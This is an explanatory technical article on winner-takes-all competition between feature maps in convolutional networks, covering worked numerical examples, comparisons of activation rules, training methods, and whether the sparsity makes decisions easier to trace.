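# Winner-takes-all competition between feature maps in convolutional networks, and whether it makes individual decisions easier to trace

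## What does it mean for feature maps to compete?

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by running many small pattern detectors over it, then running further detectors over the results, for several layers. In an ordinary network, every detector that responds passes its response on. Some researchers instead divide the detectors in a layer into small groups. At each place in the image, only the detector with the strongest response in its group passes its value on, and the others output zero. This is winner-takes-all competition, and several of the people who use it argue that it makes a network's decisions easier to explain, since fewer detectors take part in each one.

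### From an image to a class score

A grey image nine pixels in size is enough to show the parts. Larger numbers stand for brighter pixels:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. (Usually it also adds a learned constant, the bias, which is zero here.) Take the filter

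$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives a high value where a patch is brighter on the right than on the left. On the top-left patch the sum is 1 + 2 − 0 − 0 = 3. One pixel further right it is 5 + 3 − 1 − 2 = 5. The two lower patches give 3 and −1. These four results, kept in their places, form a 2 by 2 grid. That grid is the filter's feature map, also called a channel, and each position in it is a location. Real maps are bigger: Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, gives the example of a 3 by 3 filter that slides over a 32 by 32 image and produces 900 values, one per location.

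The network then applies an activation function to each value, usually ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the −1 in map A becomes 0. A layer is a set of filters applied to the same input, followed by the activation function. The next layer takes the whole stack of maps as its input. According to the introduction to such networks in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), early layers tend to detect edges and blobs, middle layers textures and repeated stripes, and deep layers whatever best separates the classes.

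Many networks also have skip connections. A skip connection adds the input of a few layers directly to their output, so information can reach the end of the network by more than one route.

The network ends by computing a score for each class, or possible answer. In a common design, it averages each map of the last layer over all locations, multiplies each average by a weight learned for that class, and adds up the products. The class with the highest score is the network's decision.

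### The competition by hand

Three more filters complete the example. B responds where a patch is brighter at the bottom than at the top. C adds up the two pixels on the falling diagonal, D the two on the rising diagonal:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Maps A and B form one group, C and D another. The group size, which the literature often writes as ℓ, is therefore 2. After ReLU, and before any competition, the four maps hold these values:

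| Map | Group | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

At each location the layer now compares A with B, and C with D. It keeps the larger value of each pair and sets the smaller one to zero:

| Map | Group | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
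|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The competition reduces the number of values above zero from fourteen of the sixteen to eight. Values compete only with others in the same column. Map A has the value 3 at two locations. It keeps the 3 at the top left, where B has 1, but loses the 3 at the bottom left, where B has 5. A small value can also survive while larger ones elsewhere are removed. B's 1 at the bottom right remains because it competes only with a 0, while C loses all three of its 4s. Winning therefore shows only that a value is strong relative to its group at that location.

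Feature maps compete separately at each location, so a strong response in one place does not remove responses elsewhere in the image. With ℓ = 2, each location keeps at most two values. Loverich's network, whose groups are built around classes and may have several winners, also selects among filters at each position rather than among positions in the image.

Other winner-takes-all designs use different rules. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, made locations within each map compete. They kept only the largest value in each map while training a network to reconstruct its input, then switched the rule off. Map A would keep its 5 and lose both 3s, regardless of B's values. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2018), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition*, made maps compete for the whole image at once. They summed each map's values over all locations,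 without ReLU, and drew one winner per group at random, with better odds for larger sums. A's sum is 10 and B's is 6, which gives A a chance of about 98% under their formula. If A wins, B's 5 at the bottom left is lost, although B was the stronger map there. A list of winners therefore means something different in each of these networks.

### Where the rule came from

The idea is older in neuroscience than in computing. Studies of the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum found cells that excite their close neighbours and inhibit cells over a wider area. This lateral inhibition lets a strong response silence weaker ones nearby. *A learning framework for winner-take-all networks with stochastic synapses* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of model of this process. In the first, the winner sends an all-or-nothing signal. In the second, the winner's signal reflects how strong its input was.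 The tables above show the second kind.

In computing, competition was first used for learning. In competitive learning, units compete over each training example and only the winner adjusts its weights. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) used this method to train an early ancestor of today's convolutional networks. The network's cells were arranged in planes, which correspond to feature maps. For each small area of the image, the training procedure picked the cell with the largest output across all the planes. If it picked several cells from the same plane, it kept only the one with the largest output. It then strengthened that cell's input connections and applied the same change to the rest of the plane.

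The neocognitron's cells, then, competed over which of them would learn. Separate inhibitory cells reduced their outputs in proportion to the average activity nearby, so more than one plane could respond at the same place. Still, Fukushima already expected competition to make units specialise. He argued that two planes would not end up detecting the same feature, and the encyclopedia article *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 2007) described the outcome as an automatic "division of labor" among the cells.

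Competition over outputs entered modern deep learning in 2013, when Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, in *Compete to Compute*, trained networks made of small blocks of units, with two units per block in all their experiments. Only the unit with the highest value in each block passed that value on, and the training signal flowed back only through the winners. This competition replaced ReLU in these layers. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), the same group noted that ReLU is closely related, because each unit's input competes with a fixed value of zero.

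In the one convolutional experiment in *Compete to Compute*, on handwritten digits, the convolutional layers used ordinary ReLU and only the fully connected layers on top of them competed. The paper is therefore not quite the origin of competition between feature maps, although it is sometimes taken to be. Wang and JaJa (2013), in *From Maxout to Channel-Out*, did apply competition to feature maps, selecting a winner across groups of maps after each convolution. They also stressed a difference from maxout, a related design, that matters for tracing a decision. In maxout, the units of a group share one set of outgoing connections, so the next layer receives the largest value but not which unit produced it, whereas in a channel-out network each unit has its own outgoing connections, so the identity of the winner affects everything downstream.

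DecisiveNets, the design that makes the most direct claim about explaining decisions, came by another road. Gripon and Berrou (2011), in *Sparse neural networks with large learning diversity*, had built an associative memory, a network that stores messages and recovers a whole message from a part. They split its neurons into clusters and allowed one active neuron per cluster. With four clusters of 16 neurons, each cluster encodes four bits, and a 16-bit message is a choice of four neurons, which the network stores by connecting them all to each other. To recall a message, each neuron counts the signals it receives. The neuron with the highest count in its cluster outputs 1 and the others 0. (In a tie, several may stay on.)

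In *DecisiveNets*, Gripon, Lassance and Boukli Hacene (2020) tried to turn an ordinary deep network into a stack of such memories during training, with groups of feature maps as the clusters. They changed the rule only by letting the winner keep its value instead of outputting 1, which worked slightly better in their tests. They suspected that the value helps when a group has no clear winner. Their chapter cites neither Wang and JaJa nor *Compete to Compute*, and Gripon's lecture slides, *Structured Clique Networks as Efficient Associative Memories* (2021), present DecisiveNets as an application of the clustered memories. Researchers thus introduced much the same operation to convolutional networks at least twice, once as a better activation function and once as a memory.

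### What tracing a decision involves

Gripon and colleagues write that because the operations are so simple, "it is quite straight-forward to understand the decisions taken by a specific ...". In *DISCOVER*, Panousis and Chatzis (2023) make a similar case for networks whose winners are drawn at random. They argue that only the few active neurons need a description, "thus facilitating the direct investigation of the network's decision process". Gripon and colleagues refer only to a single layer, and they left using visualisation tools to understand their networks' decisions for future work.

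Tracing a decision means identifying which units, locations and inputs produced a particular output, and how much each contributed. People may want different things from such a trace.

They may simply want a short list of active units, which competition produces by construction. With two units per group, at most half can be active, and with four, at most a quarter. Panousis and Chatzis report layers with only about 4% active. But a list of winners doesn't show how much each one contributes to the decision. Suppose the four maps above are the last layer of a network, and one class weights the averages of A, B, C and D by 1, 2, −1 and 0. After the competition those averages are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 4.75, so the class score is 2 + 3 − 0.5 + 0 = 4.5. Map D wins at three of the four locations and has the largest values in the table, but it contributes nothing to this score because its weight is 0.

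Or they may want units with a meaning they can name, such as "wheel" or "striped fur". A short list of units helps little if each one is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can partly measure whether a unit has a nameable meaning by checking how well its responses overlap with labelled parts of images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) applied this method to networks of several architectures and found the units of deep networks significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes for the same representation. Those were ordinary networks, so finding some nameable units in a competing network is not enough to show that competition produced them.

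The most demanding test of an explanation is to change a unit identified as important and check whether the output changes as predicted. This tests faithfulness, which is whether the explanation matches what the network computes or merely looks plausible. An explanation can look plausible and still be far from faithful. *ConwayNet* (2026) examines networks with a form of lateral inhibition and their saliency maps, which mark the pixels an output is most sensitive to. In the fully connected networks, the maps looked plausible because they favoured the object in the picture, but they reflected a sensitivity built into the inhibition and not what the network relied on.

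Competition also makes the intervention harder to define. Suppose we want to know how much A's 3 at the top left matters to the score of 4.5. If we set it to zero after the competition, A's average falls by 0.75 and the score drops to 3.75. If we set it to zero before the competition, B's 1 wins the location instead, B's average rises by 0.25 with a weight of 2, and the score drops only to 4.25. Both results are correct, but the first measures how much that value contributed to the score, while the second measures how much the score depended on map A having a response there at all.

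## What does a competing layer compute?

The two ways of removing A's 3 gave different results because a competing layer's output depends on both which map wins and how large the winning value is. Putting the same numbers through several other activation functions shows how they treat these two things differently.

### The same six numbers under different rules

In DecisiveNets, Gripon and colleagues apply ReLU to every value first and then keep only the largest value in each group. For a group with values $z_1, \dots, z_\ell$ at one location, map $j$ outputs

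$$y_j = \begin{cases} r_j & \text{if } r_j = \max(r_1, \dots, r_\ell) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } r_j = \max(z_j, 0).$$

If every value in the group is negative, ReLU turns them all into zeros and the group outputs nothing else. Zero is therefore an extra competitor in every group. With ℓ = 1 there are no other maps to beat, and the rule is plain ReLU. (During training the network moves gradually from ReLU to this rule, but it uses only the rule itself on new images.)

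Suppose a layer has six maps in three groups of two, and at one location they hold the values 5 and 4, 3 and 1, −1 and −2. Different rules turn these values into different outputs:

| Rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values before activation | 5, 4 | 3, 1 | −1, −2 |
| ReLU alone | 5, 4 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| DecisiveNets | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| *Compete to Compute* | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | −1, 0 |
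| Loverich, one winner per group | 5, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Maxout | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| k-winners, with k = 3 | 5, 4 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three rules that pick a winner within each group give different results only for group 3. In *Compete to Compute*, Srivastava and colleagues used no ReLU in the competing layers, so the highest value wins even when it is negative. Exactly one map per group is active, whereas two ReLU units can both be active or both be inactive. Loverich ranks values by absolute value and keeps the winner's sign, so −2 beats −1. For the same two values, the winner can therefore be the first map, the second map or neither, depending on the network.

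The rules also treat ties differently. Srivastava and colleagues let the map with the lower index win, while the DecisiveNets formula keeps every value equal to the maximum, so two maps tied at a positive maximum both pass it on.

*Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) introduced maxout, which outputs only the maximum of each group. In convolutional networks, it takes the maximum across several feature maps at each location, so six maps in groups of two, for example, become three. Maxout drops the losing values rather than replacing them with zeros, so its output is, in the paper's words, "not sparse at all".

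Each map in a winner-takes-all layer has its own outgoing weights, whereas the maps of a maxout group share theirs. Suppose a unit in the next layer gives the first map of group 1 a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1. If the first map wins with a 5, the unit receives 10. If the second wins with a 5, the unit receives −5. With maxout, a 5 has the same effect whichever map it came from.

Separate weights let a network represent more functions. Wang and JaJa proved that a two-layer network with a single competing group, if the group is large enough, can approximate any function made of finitely many continuous pieces, even if the function jumps between pieces. The corresponding proof by Goodfellow and colleagues covers only continuous functions.

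The k-winners rule in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) keeps the k largest values in a whole layer, without dividing it into groups, and sets the rest to zero. In the table, the 4 survives although its group contains a larger value. For convolutional networks, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng ranked the values of all maps at all locations together, which worked best in their tests, and kept a fixed share, such as 10% or 20%. Most of the surviving values can then come from one busy part of an image, leaving another part with no active map. Competition within groups prevents this because values at different locations never compete.

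Variants of k-winners are now used to interpret language models. One example is the sparse autoencoders in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), networks that re-express a language model's internal values as a small number of active features. They keep the k features with the highest scores and then apply ReLU, so fewer than k may be active.

### One linear formula for each pattern of winners

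For a fixed pattern of winners, a competing layer only multiplies and adds. The nine-pixel image shows what follows from this. Its class score of 4.5 came from A's values at the two top locations, B's values at the two bottom locations and C's value at the top left, with class weights of 1, 2 and −1. (D's values had a weight of 0.) Each of these values is a sum of pixels, some with a minus sign. Collecting the terms for each pixel gives one weight per pixel:

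$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 & 1 \\ -3 & -5 & -1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results gives (5 − 10 − 3 + 6 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 4.5, the same score as before. Any other image with the same winners gets its score from the same nine weights. For example, making the image twice as bright doubles every value, so the winners stay the same and the score is 9.

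Real filters have biases, which add a constant term to the formula. For a network with two competing layers it looks like this:

$$f(x) = W_3 M_2\big(W_2 M_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixels, the $W$s are the weights and the $b$s are the biases. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are masks that multiply the value of each winner by 1 and every other value by 0. For a given pair of masks, the formula multiplies out to a single set of pixel weights, $W_3 M_2 W_2 M_1 W_1$, plus a constant. Skip connections and averages add terms to the formula but leave it linear. If the network also contains max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map, one also has to record which values it kept.

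Srivastava and colleagues describe a competing network as a large collection of linear subnetworks that share weights. Each image activates one of them. Maps that lose at a location contribute nothing from that location to the next layer.

This is equally true of ReLU networks. There the pattern records which units are above zero, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, set out the geometry: the inputs that share a pattern form a region, and within it the network computes one linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar point about maxout. If we leave out the competition in the nine-pixel example and use ReLU alone, the class score is 2.75 and the pixel weights are

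$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} -4 & -3 & 1 \\ -3 & -3 & -2 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This formula is as exact as the one for the competing layer, so being able to write a single decision as a weighted sum of pixels is not a reason to prefer competition. The two layers differ in the step before, where ten filter values contribute to the ReLU score and only five to the score with competition. Whether five values are easier to understand than ten depends on what the filters detect, not on the algebra.

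### What happens near a tie

The formula holds only as long as the winners stay the same. If the two maps in a group have the values 1.00 and 0.99, the layer outputs (1.00, 0). If a very slight change in the image then makes the values 0.99 and 1.00, the layer outputs (0, 1.00).

The inputs to the competition moved by a distance of about 0.014, and the output moved by about 1.41, a hundred times as far. With ReLU the output would also have moved by 0.014, and with maxout it would have stayed at 1.00.

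When the winner changes from one map to another at a value of $v$, the output jumps by $v\sqrt{2}$, however close the two maps were beforehand. A change of winner near zero therefore moves the output only slightly. In DecisiveNets, a group can also go from one winner to none without a jump, because the winner's value shrinks to zero first. Large jumps come from groups in which two maps respond strongly and almost equally.

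The outgoing weights determine how much of the jump reaches the class score. In the nine-pixel example, A has a class weight of 1 and B has 2. If both were 5 at the bottom left and the winner changed from B to A, the score would fall by 5 × (2 − 1) / 4 = 1.25. If the two weights were equal, the score would not change, as in maxout.

Xiao and colleagues point out that the linear pieces of a k-winners network are disconnected, whereas those of a ReLU network meet at their borders. They also proved that, for a single k-winners layer with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the change in input direction that is enough to alter the set of winners.

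They say it is unclear how far this applies to competition within groups. But the number of contests alone suggests that close ones are common. A layer with 32 groups and 900 locations holds 28,800 contests for each image, and it would be surprising if none were nearly tied.

They aimed to exploit the jumps. An attacker trying to fool a network with a tiny change to an image usually follows the gradient, which is the slope of the linear formula for the current pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ReLU network from 92.9% to 0%. Under the same attack, the accuracy of a k-winners network that kept 10% of its values fell from 89.3% to 13.3%.

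This is weak evidence that the network is safe. Xiao and colleagues wanted images that fool it to be "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning harder to find, and some may still be very close to the original image. The result is useful for tracing because it suggests that the linear formula stops being accurate within a short distance of the image it describes. Explanations that rely on gradients have the same problem.

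When the values in a group are not nearly tied, a competing layer is steadier than ReLU. If they go from (1.00, 0.50) to (1.00, 0.60), its output stays at (1.00, 0), whereas the ReLU output changes by 0.10. Gripon and colleagues expected this to filter out noise. When they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 46.4% for the ordinary network, 47.6% with ℓ = 2, 50.0% with ℓ = 4 and 46.3% with ℓ = 8. The benefit at small group sizes is modest and does not grow steadily with ℓ.

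Because of this filtering, a reader of the output can't tell a narrow win from a clear one. The values (1.00, 0.99) and (1.00, 0), for example, both produce (1.00, 0). Gripon and colleagues suspected that passing on the winner's value helps when a group has no clear winner. That can only be partly right, because the value shows when the whole group responded weakly, but not when two strong maps were almost level.

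Measuring how narrowly a map won requires the values from before the competition. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* records this kind of margin for sparse autoencoders, where it is an active feature's score minus the cutoff for the top k. For a group of maps, the equivalent is the winner's value minus the runner-up's, or just the winner's value if the runner-up's is negative.

### How many patterns are possible?

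If each of $c$ groups of $\ell$ feature maps has exactly one winner, there are $\ell^c$ possible patterns at each location. Gripon and colleagues use this count to explain why small groups gave them the best accuracy, arguing that small values of $\ell$ maximise $\ell^c$. Later in the chapter, they say that $\ell = 2$ gives the maximum.

For a layer of a given width, groups of two maps (ℓ = 2) and groups of four (ℓ = 4) allow the same number of patterns of winners. A layer with 64 maps has 32 groups when ℓ = 2 and 16 when ℓ = 4, and $2^{32}$ and $4^{16}$ both equal about 4.3 billion. Groups of three allow more patterns. With 60 maps, which divide evenly into groups of two or three, ℓ = 3 allows $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, and ℓ = 2 allows $2^{30}$, or about 1.1 billion. (If ℓ could be any number, the count $\ell^{n/\ell}$ for $n$ maps would peak at ℓ = e, or about 2.72.) Networks with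 ℓ = 2 were more accurate than those with ℓ = 4 on both datasets tested, so something other than this count must explain the difference.

The formula also gives the wrong count for ordinary networks. With ℓ = 1 it gives $1^{64} = 1$ pattern, although 64 ReLU units can be on or off in $2^{64}$ ways. The formula assumes that every group has a winner. This is true in *Compete to Compute*, which doesn't use ReLU, but DecisiveNets apply ReLU first, so a group can have no winner. Each group then has ℓ + 1 possible states, and the count is $(\ell+1)^c$.

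It is easier to compare such large numbers in bits, where $2^{32}$ patterns correspond to 32 bits. For 64 maps:

| ℓ | Groups | Bits if every group has a winner | Bits if a group may have none | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 95.21% | 78.50% |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 51 | 95.25% | 79.23% |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 37 | 94.65% | 76.58% |
| 8 | 8 | 24 | 25 | 92.95% | 70.46% |

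Gripon and colleagues report these accuracies for two standard networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The layers of these networks vary in width, but at a given ℓ the number of bits is proportional to the number of maps, so the ranking is the same for every layer.

The corrected count fits the results better. From ℓ = 2 upwards, bits and accuracy both fall as ℓ increases. But the count can't fully explain the results, because going from ℓ = 1 to ℓ = 2 removes 13 bits without lowering accuracy. Larger groups also leave fewer active values for the next layer, and these experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of the number of patterns. Each CIFAR-100 figure comes from a single run, so the small gain at ℓ = 2 may be chance.

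A more basic reason for caution is that a network may not use all the patterns available to it. In the nine-pixel example, two groups of two allow nine patterns per location, counting the state with no winner. But C and D only add up pixels, which cannot be negative, so one of them always wins unless both are zero for a patch. Outside that case, only six patterns are possible.

Hanin and Rolnick found a much larger gap in fully connected ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. They counted the patterns that occur on a flat, two-dimensional slice through the space of possible images. Before training, the number was roughly half the square of the number of units, and it changed little during training. Three layers of 20 units would therefore have about 1,800 patterns, compared with a theoretical maximum of $2^{60}$ (about a billion billion). The slice contains only a small part of the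 input space, but they also proved a limit on the average number of patterns across the full space, and this limit does not grow with depth as the theoretical maximum does.

These results do not transfer directly to competing feature maps, because the theorem concerns ReLU and excludes networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as every convolutional network does. A single layer can reach all $2^m$ patterns if it has $m$ units and at least as many inputs. Still, the formula $(\ell+1)^c$ is only an upper bound. Finding out how many patterns a trained DecisiveNet uses would require running images through it and counting the patterns that occur.

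### Drawing the winner at random

In stochastic competition, the largest value is the most likely to win, but it can lose. *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) gives a three-step version for convolutional layers in which maps compete separately at each location.

Each map in the group first computes its value by ordinary convolution, with no ReLU. A softmax then turns the group's values into probabilities:

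$$P(\text{map } j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_\ell}}$$

Finally, the layer draws one winner at random according to these probabilities. The winner passes on its value $z_j$ unchanged, and the other maps output zero.

Of the six numbers used above, the values 5 and 4 give the first map a 73% chance of winning and the second 27%. The values 3 and 1 give 88% and 12%. The values −1 and −2 again give 73% and 27%, because only the difference between the values matters. Whichever map wins this last group passes on a negative number. Panousis and Chatzis note that outputs in their own networks can likewise be positive, negative or exactly zero.

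Every group has a winner under this rule, so the count $\ell^c$ is correct. But winning implies less about a map's response than it does in DecisiveNets, because a map can win even if it is not the strongest in its group and responds negatively to the patch.

The whole pattern of winners is also unlikely to repeat. In the six-number example, the strongest map in each of the three groups wins in only 47% of draws. With 32 groups, each led by a margin of 1, the strongest maps would all win at a given location about once in 23,000 draws. These odds depend on the scale of the values. If all the values were ten times larger, the leads would be 10 instead of 1, and the strongest map in each group would almost always win.

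Random drawing also changes what happens near a tie. At (1.00, 0.99) the first map wins with a probability of 50.25%, and at (0.99, 1.00) with 49.75%. The average output over many draws therefore moves by only about 0.014, as it would with ReLU, but each draw still keeps one map and zeroes the other. The output can therefore jump between runs on the same image, whereas under the hard rule it may jump when the image changes slightly. With two maps this close, the stochastic output jumps in about half of all repeated runs.

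In their 2018 design, Panousis and colleagues drew a single winner per group for the whole image. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) kept that rule. The paper that draws a winner at each location presents its rule as the 2018 variant, although the formulas differ, so anyone comparing winners across these papers needs to check which rule each network used.

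The number of draws behind a prediction also varies. In the location-by-location experiments, Panousis and colleagues used a single draw per prediction, although their method also allows averaging the outputs of several. The other 2021 paper averaged the outputs of five draws and found no further improvement from using more. Each such prediction has five lists of winners, and the same map can win on some and lose on others.

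## Can such a network be trained without losing accuracy?

Networks whose feature maps compete in groups of two have been about as accurate as ordinary ones. Larger groups usually reduce accuracy. These results depend on special training methods, because the usual method doesn't indicate which map should win.

### Why choosing a winner obstructs training

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the network's error, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation calculates these rates of change, starting at the class scores and working back to the first layer.

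The nine-pixel example shows the difficulty. At the bottom left, map B wins with 5 against A's 3, and adds 5 × 2 / 4 = 2.5 to the class score. Suppose the score is too high. The gradient shows that lowering B's value by 1 would lower the score by 0.5. If A won instead, its 3 would add only 0.75 and the score would fall by 1.75, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. While A is losing, small changes in its value don't affect the score, so A's filter learns nothing from this location, and it would learn nothing at all if A lost everywhere on every image.

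The general problem, as *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) describes it, is that the choice of winner has a slope of zero almost everywhere and no defined slope at a tie. The winner can still learn if it passes on its value, and Srivastava and colleagues trained their networks this way, through the winners alone. If it outputs a fixed 1 instead, as in the associative memories behind DecisiveNets, it too has no slope to learn from.

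### Raising the sharpness during training

Gripon and colleagues start with an ordinary ReLU network and bring in the competition gradually. Let $r_j$ be map $j$'s value after ReLU and $r_{\max}$ the largest value in its group. During training, map $j$ outputs

$$y_j = r_j \, e^{-t\,(r_{\max} - r_j)}$$

(They write this as a softmax divided by its largest entry, which comes to the same thing.) The winner always passes on its full value. The others lose more of theirs the further they are behind, and the number $t$ sets how harsh this is. Gripon and colleagues call $t$ a temperature, but "sharpness" describes it better, since a higher $t$ means a stricter contest. For two pairs of maps, the weaker map passes on:

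| Sharpness t | Weaker map of (5, 4) | Weaker map of (1.00, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.62 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00004 |

The sharpness grows exponentially over 300 epochs (passes through the training images). If it goes from 1 to 1,000, it reaches 10 after 100 epochs and 100 after 200. The network therefore settles clear contests earlier in training than close ones. After training, a hard maximum replaces the formula.

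Gripon and colleagues found it best to treat the exponential factor as a constant when computing gradients. A map that passes on 37% of its value then receives 37% of the training signal. The gradient still contains no information about which map should win, but maps that are only slightly behind the winner keep learning for most of the run.

The starting and final sharpness were chosen by grid search, which tries many combinations and compares the results. The paper reports that the choice matters very little as long as the final sharpness is high enough. This holds for CIFAR-10 with ℓ = 2, where nine combinations gave accuracies between 94.56% and 95.25%. For CIFAR-100 with ℓ = 4, however, accuracy ranged from 53.00% to 76.89%. The worst run went from 0.1 to 100, while a run from 10 to 100 reached 76.80%, so the starting value also matters. One plausible reason is the switch to a hard maximum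 at the end. At a sharpness of 100, a map that trails the strongest by 0.01 still passes on 37% of its value, and the switch removes this at once. A network trained under fairly sharp competition from the start may depend less on these weaker maps.

### Training with random winners

A random draw has no slope either. The stochastic networks get around this with the Gumbel-softmax method, which keeps the randomness separate from the values. For each map, it takes the logarithm of the map's probability of winning, $p_j$, and adds noise $g_j = -\log(-\log V_j)$, where $V_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the map with the largest total wins, each map wins exactly as often as its probability says. The method then replaces this choice with a softmax, which gives every map a share:

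$$\text{share}_j = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\log p_j + g_j}{\tau}\right)$$

Here a *lower* τ gives the winning map a larger share. For example, maps with values 5 and 4 have a 73% and a 27% chance of winning. If their random numbers are 0.5 and 0.8, their totals are 0.05 and 0.19, so the second map wins. With τ = 0.67, the setting in these networks, their shares are 0.45 and 0.55.

In *Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations*, Panousis, Antoniadis and Chatzis (2022) used the shares themselves during training, so both maps passed on about half their value. On new images, they drew a single winner. In DISCOVER, Panousis and Chatzis switched to the straight-through version, which they say converges better. The layer outputs the hard result, 0 and 4, but backpropagation calculates the slopes as if the shares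 had been 0.45 and 0.55. Both maps then receive a training signal, which includes whether a larger share for either would reduce the error. However, these slopes belong to a function the network doesn't compute.

Both methods also add a penalty that grows as a group's win probabilities move away from an even split. This helps keep every map in contention, but it also discourages the clear winners that someone tracing a decision would want.

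A simpler option is to use an ordinary softmax and hope that it produces a clear winner on its own. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, tried this in a network with a single competing layer and found that it tended not to. They switched to the straight-through method, with winners that output 1. In a test with five groups of five units and 30 tasks, three of five runs then solved the tasks perfectly. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so this training is not fully reliable.

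Randomness seems to help a little. Panousis and colleagues compared picking winners randomly with always picking the largest value, using a standard network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. In groups of two, the error was 6.23% with random winners and 6.34% with the largest value. In groups of four, it was 6.85% and 7.01%. Differences this small suggest that a network could always pick the largest value, and so give the same list of winners every time for a given input, with little loss of accuracy.

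### Learning without gradients

Hebbian learning avoids the problem by not using gradients. It strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, with no error signal from the class scores. Combined with competitive learning, the method behind the neocognitron, it moves only the winning filter, a little towards the patch that filter has just won:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, y\,(x - w)$$

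where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weight, $y$ the winner's output and $\eta$ a small step size.

In *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, Nimmo and Mondragón (2025) trained three convolutional layers this way, with all the maps in a layer competing at each location. They trained the filters in one pass through the images, without labels, then froze them and trained an ordinary classifier on top for 20 epochs. Without competition, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.9%. Their best winner-takes-all version added inhibition between neighbouring locations and a learning rule with an adjustable threshold. It averaged 75.2% over the last ten epochs of five runs, the same as backpropagation on the same architecture. Soft competition reached 77.5%.

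The backpropagation network in this comparison is a weak baseline. It was trained for only 20 epochs, without the whitening step (which removes correlations between pixels) used for the hard-competition networks. The ResNet-18 that Gripon and colleagues used reaches 95% on the same images. The same caution applies to STL-10, a small set of larger photographs, where hard competition scored 69.5% and backpropagation 58.2%. On handwritten digits, backpropagation was slightly ahead, at 98.5% against 98.3%. Depth is also a problem. When Nimmo and Mondragón rebuilt an earlier hard-competition design, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.7% with three layers to 52.8% with four.

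Their description also leaves some doubt about whether the losing maps stay inactive after training, or whether competition only decides which filters learn. Loverich states that the same selection applies in training and prediction. That network keeps 80 of its 1,280 maps (6.25%) active at each location. With three layers, it averaged 80.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over four runs. A convolutional network can therefore learn with very few active maps, though this one is much less accurate than a modern network.

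### What larger groups cost

DecisiveNets used the same group size in every layer. The few-shot columns come from a separate test of how well the networks' features transfer to new classes.

| ℓ | Most maps that can be active | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, few-shot | ResNet-50, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95.21% | 78.50% | 82.74% | 83.94% |
| 2 | 50% | 95.25% | 79.23% | 83.78% | 85.44% |
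| 4 | 25% | 94.65% | 76.58% | 84.21% | 84.83% |
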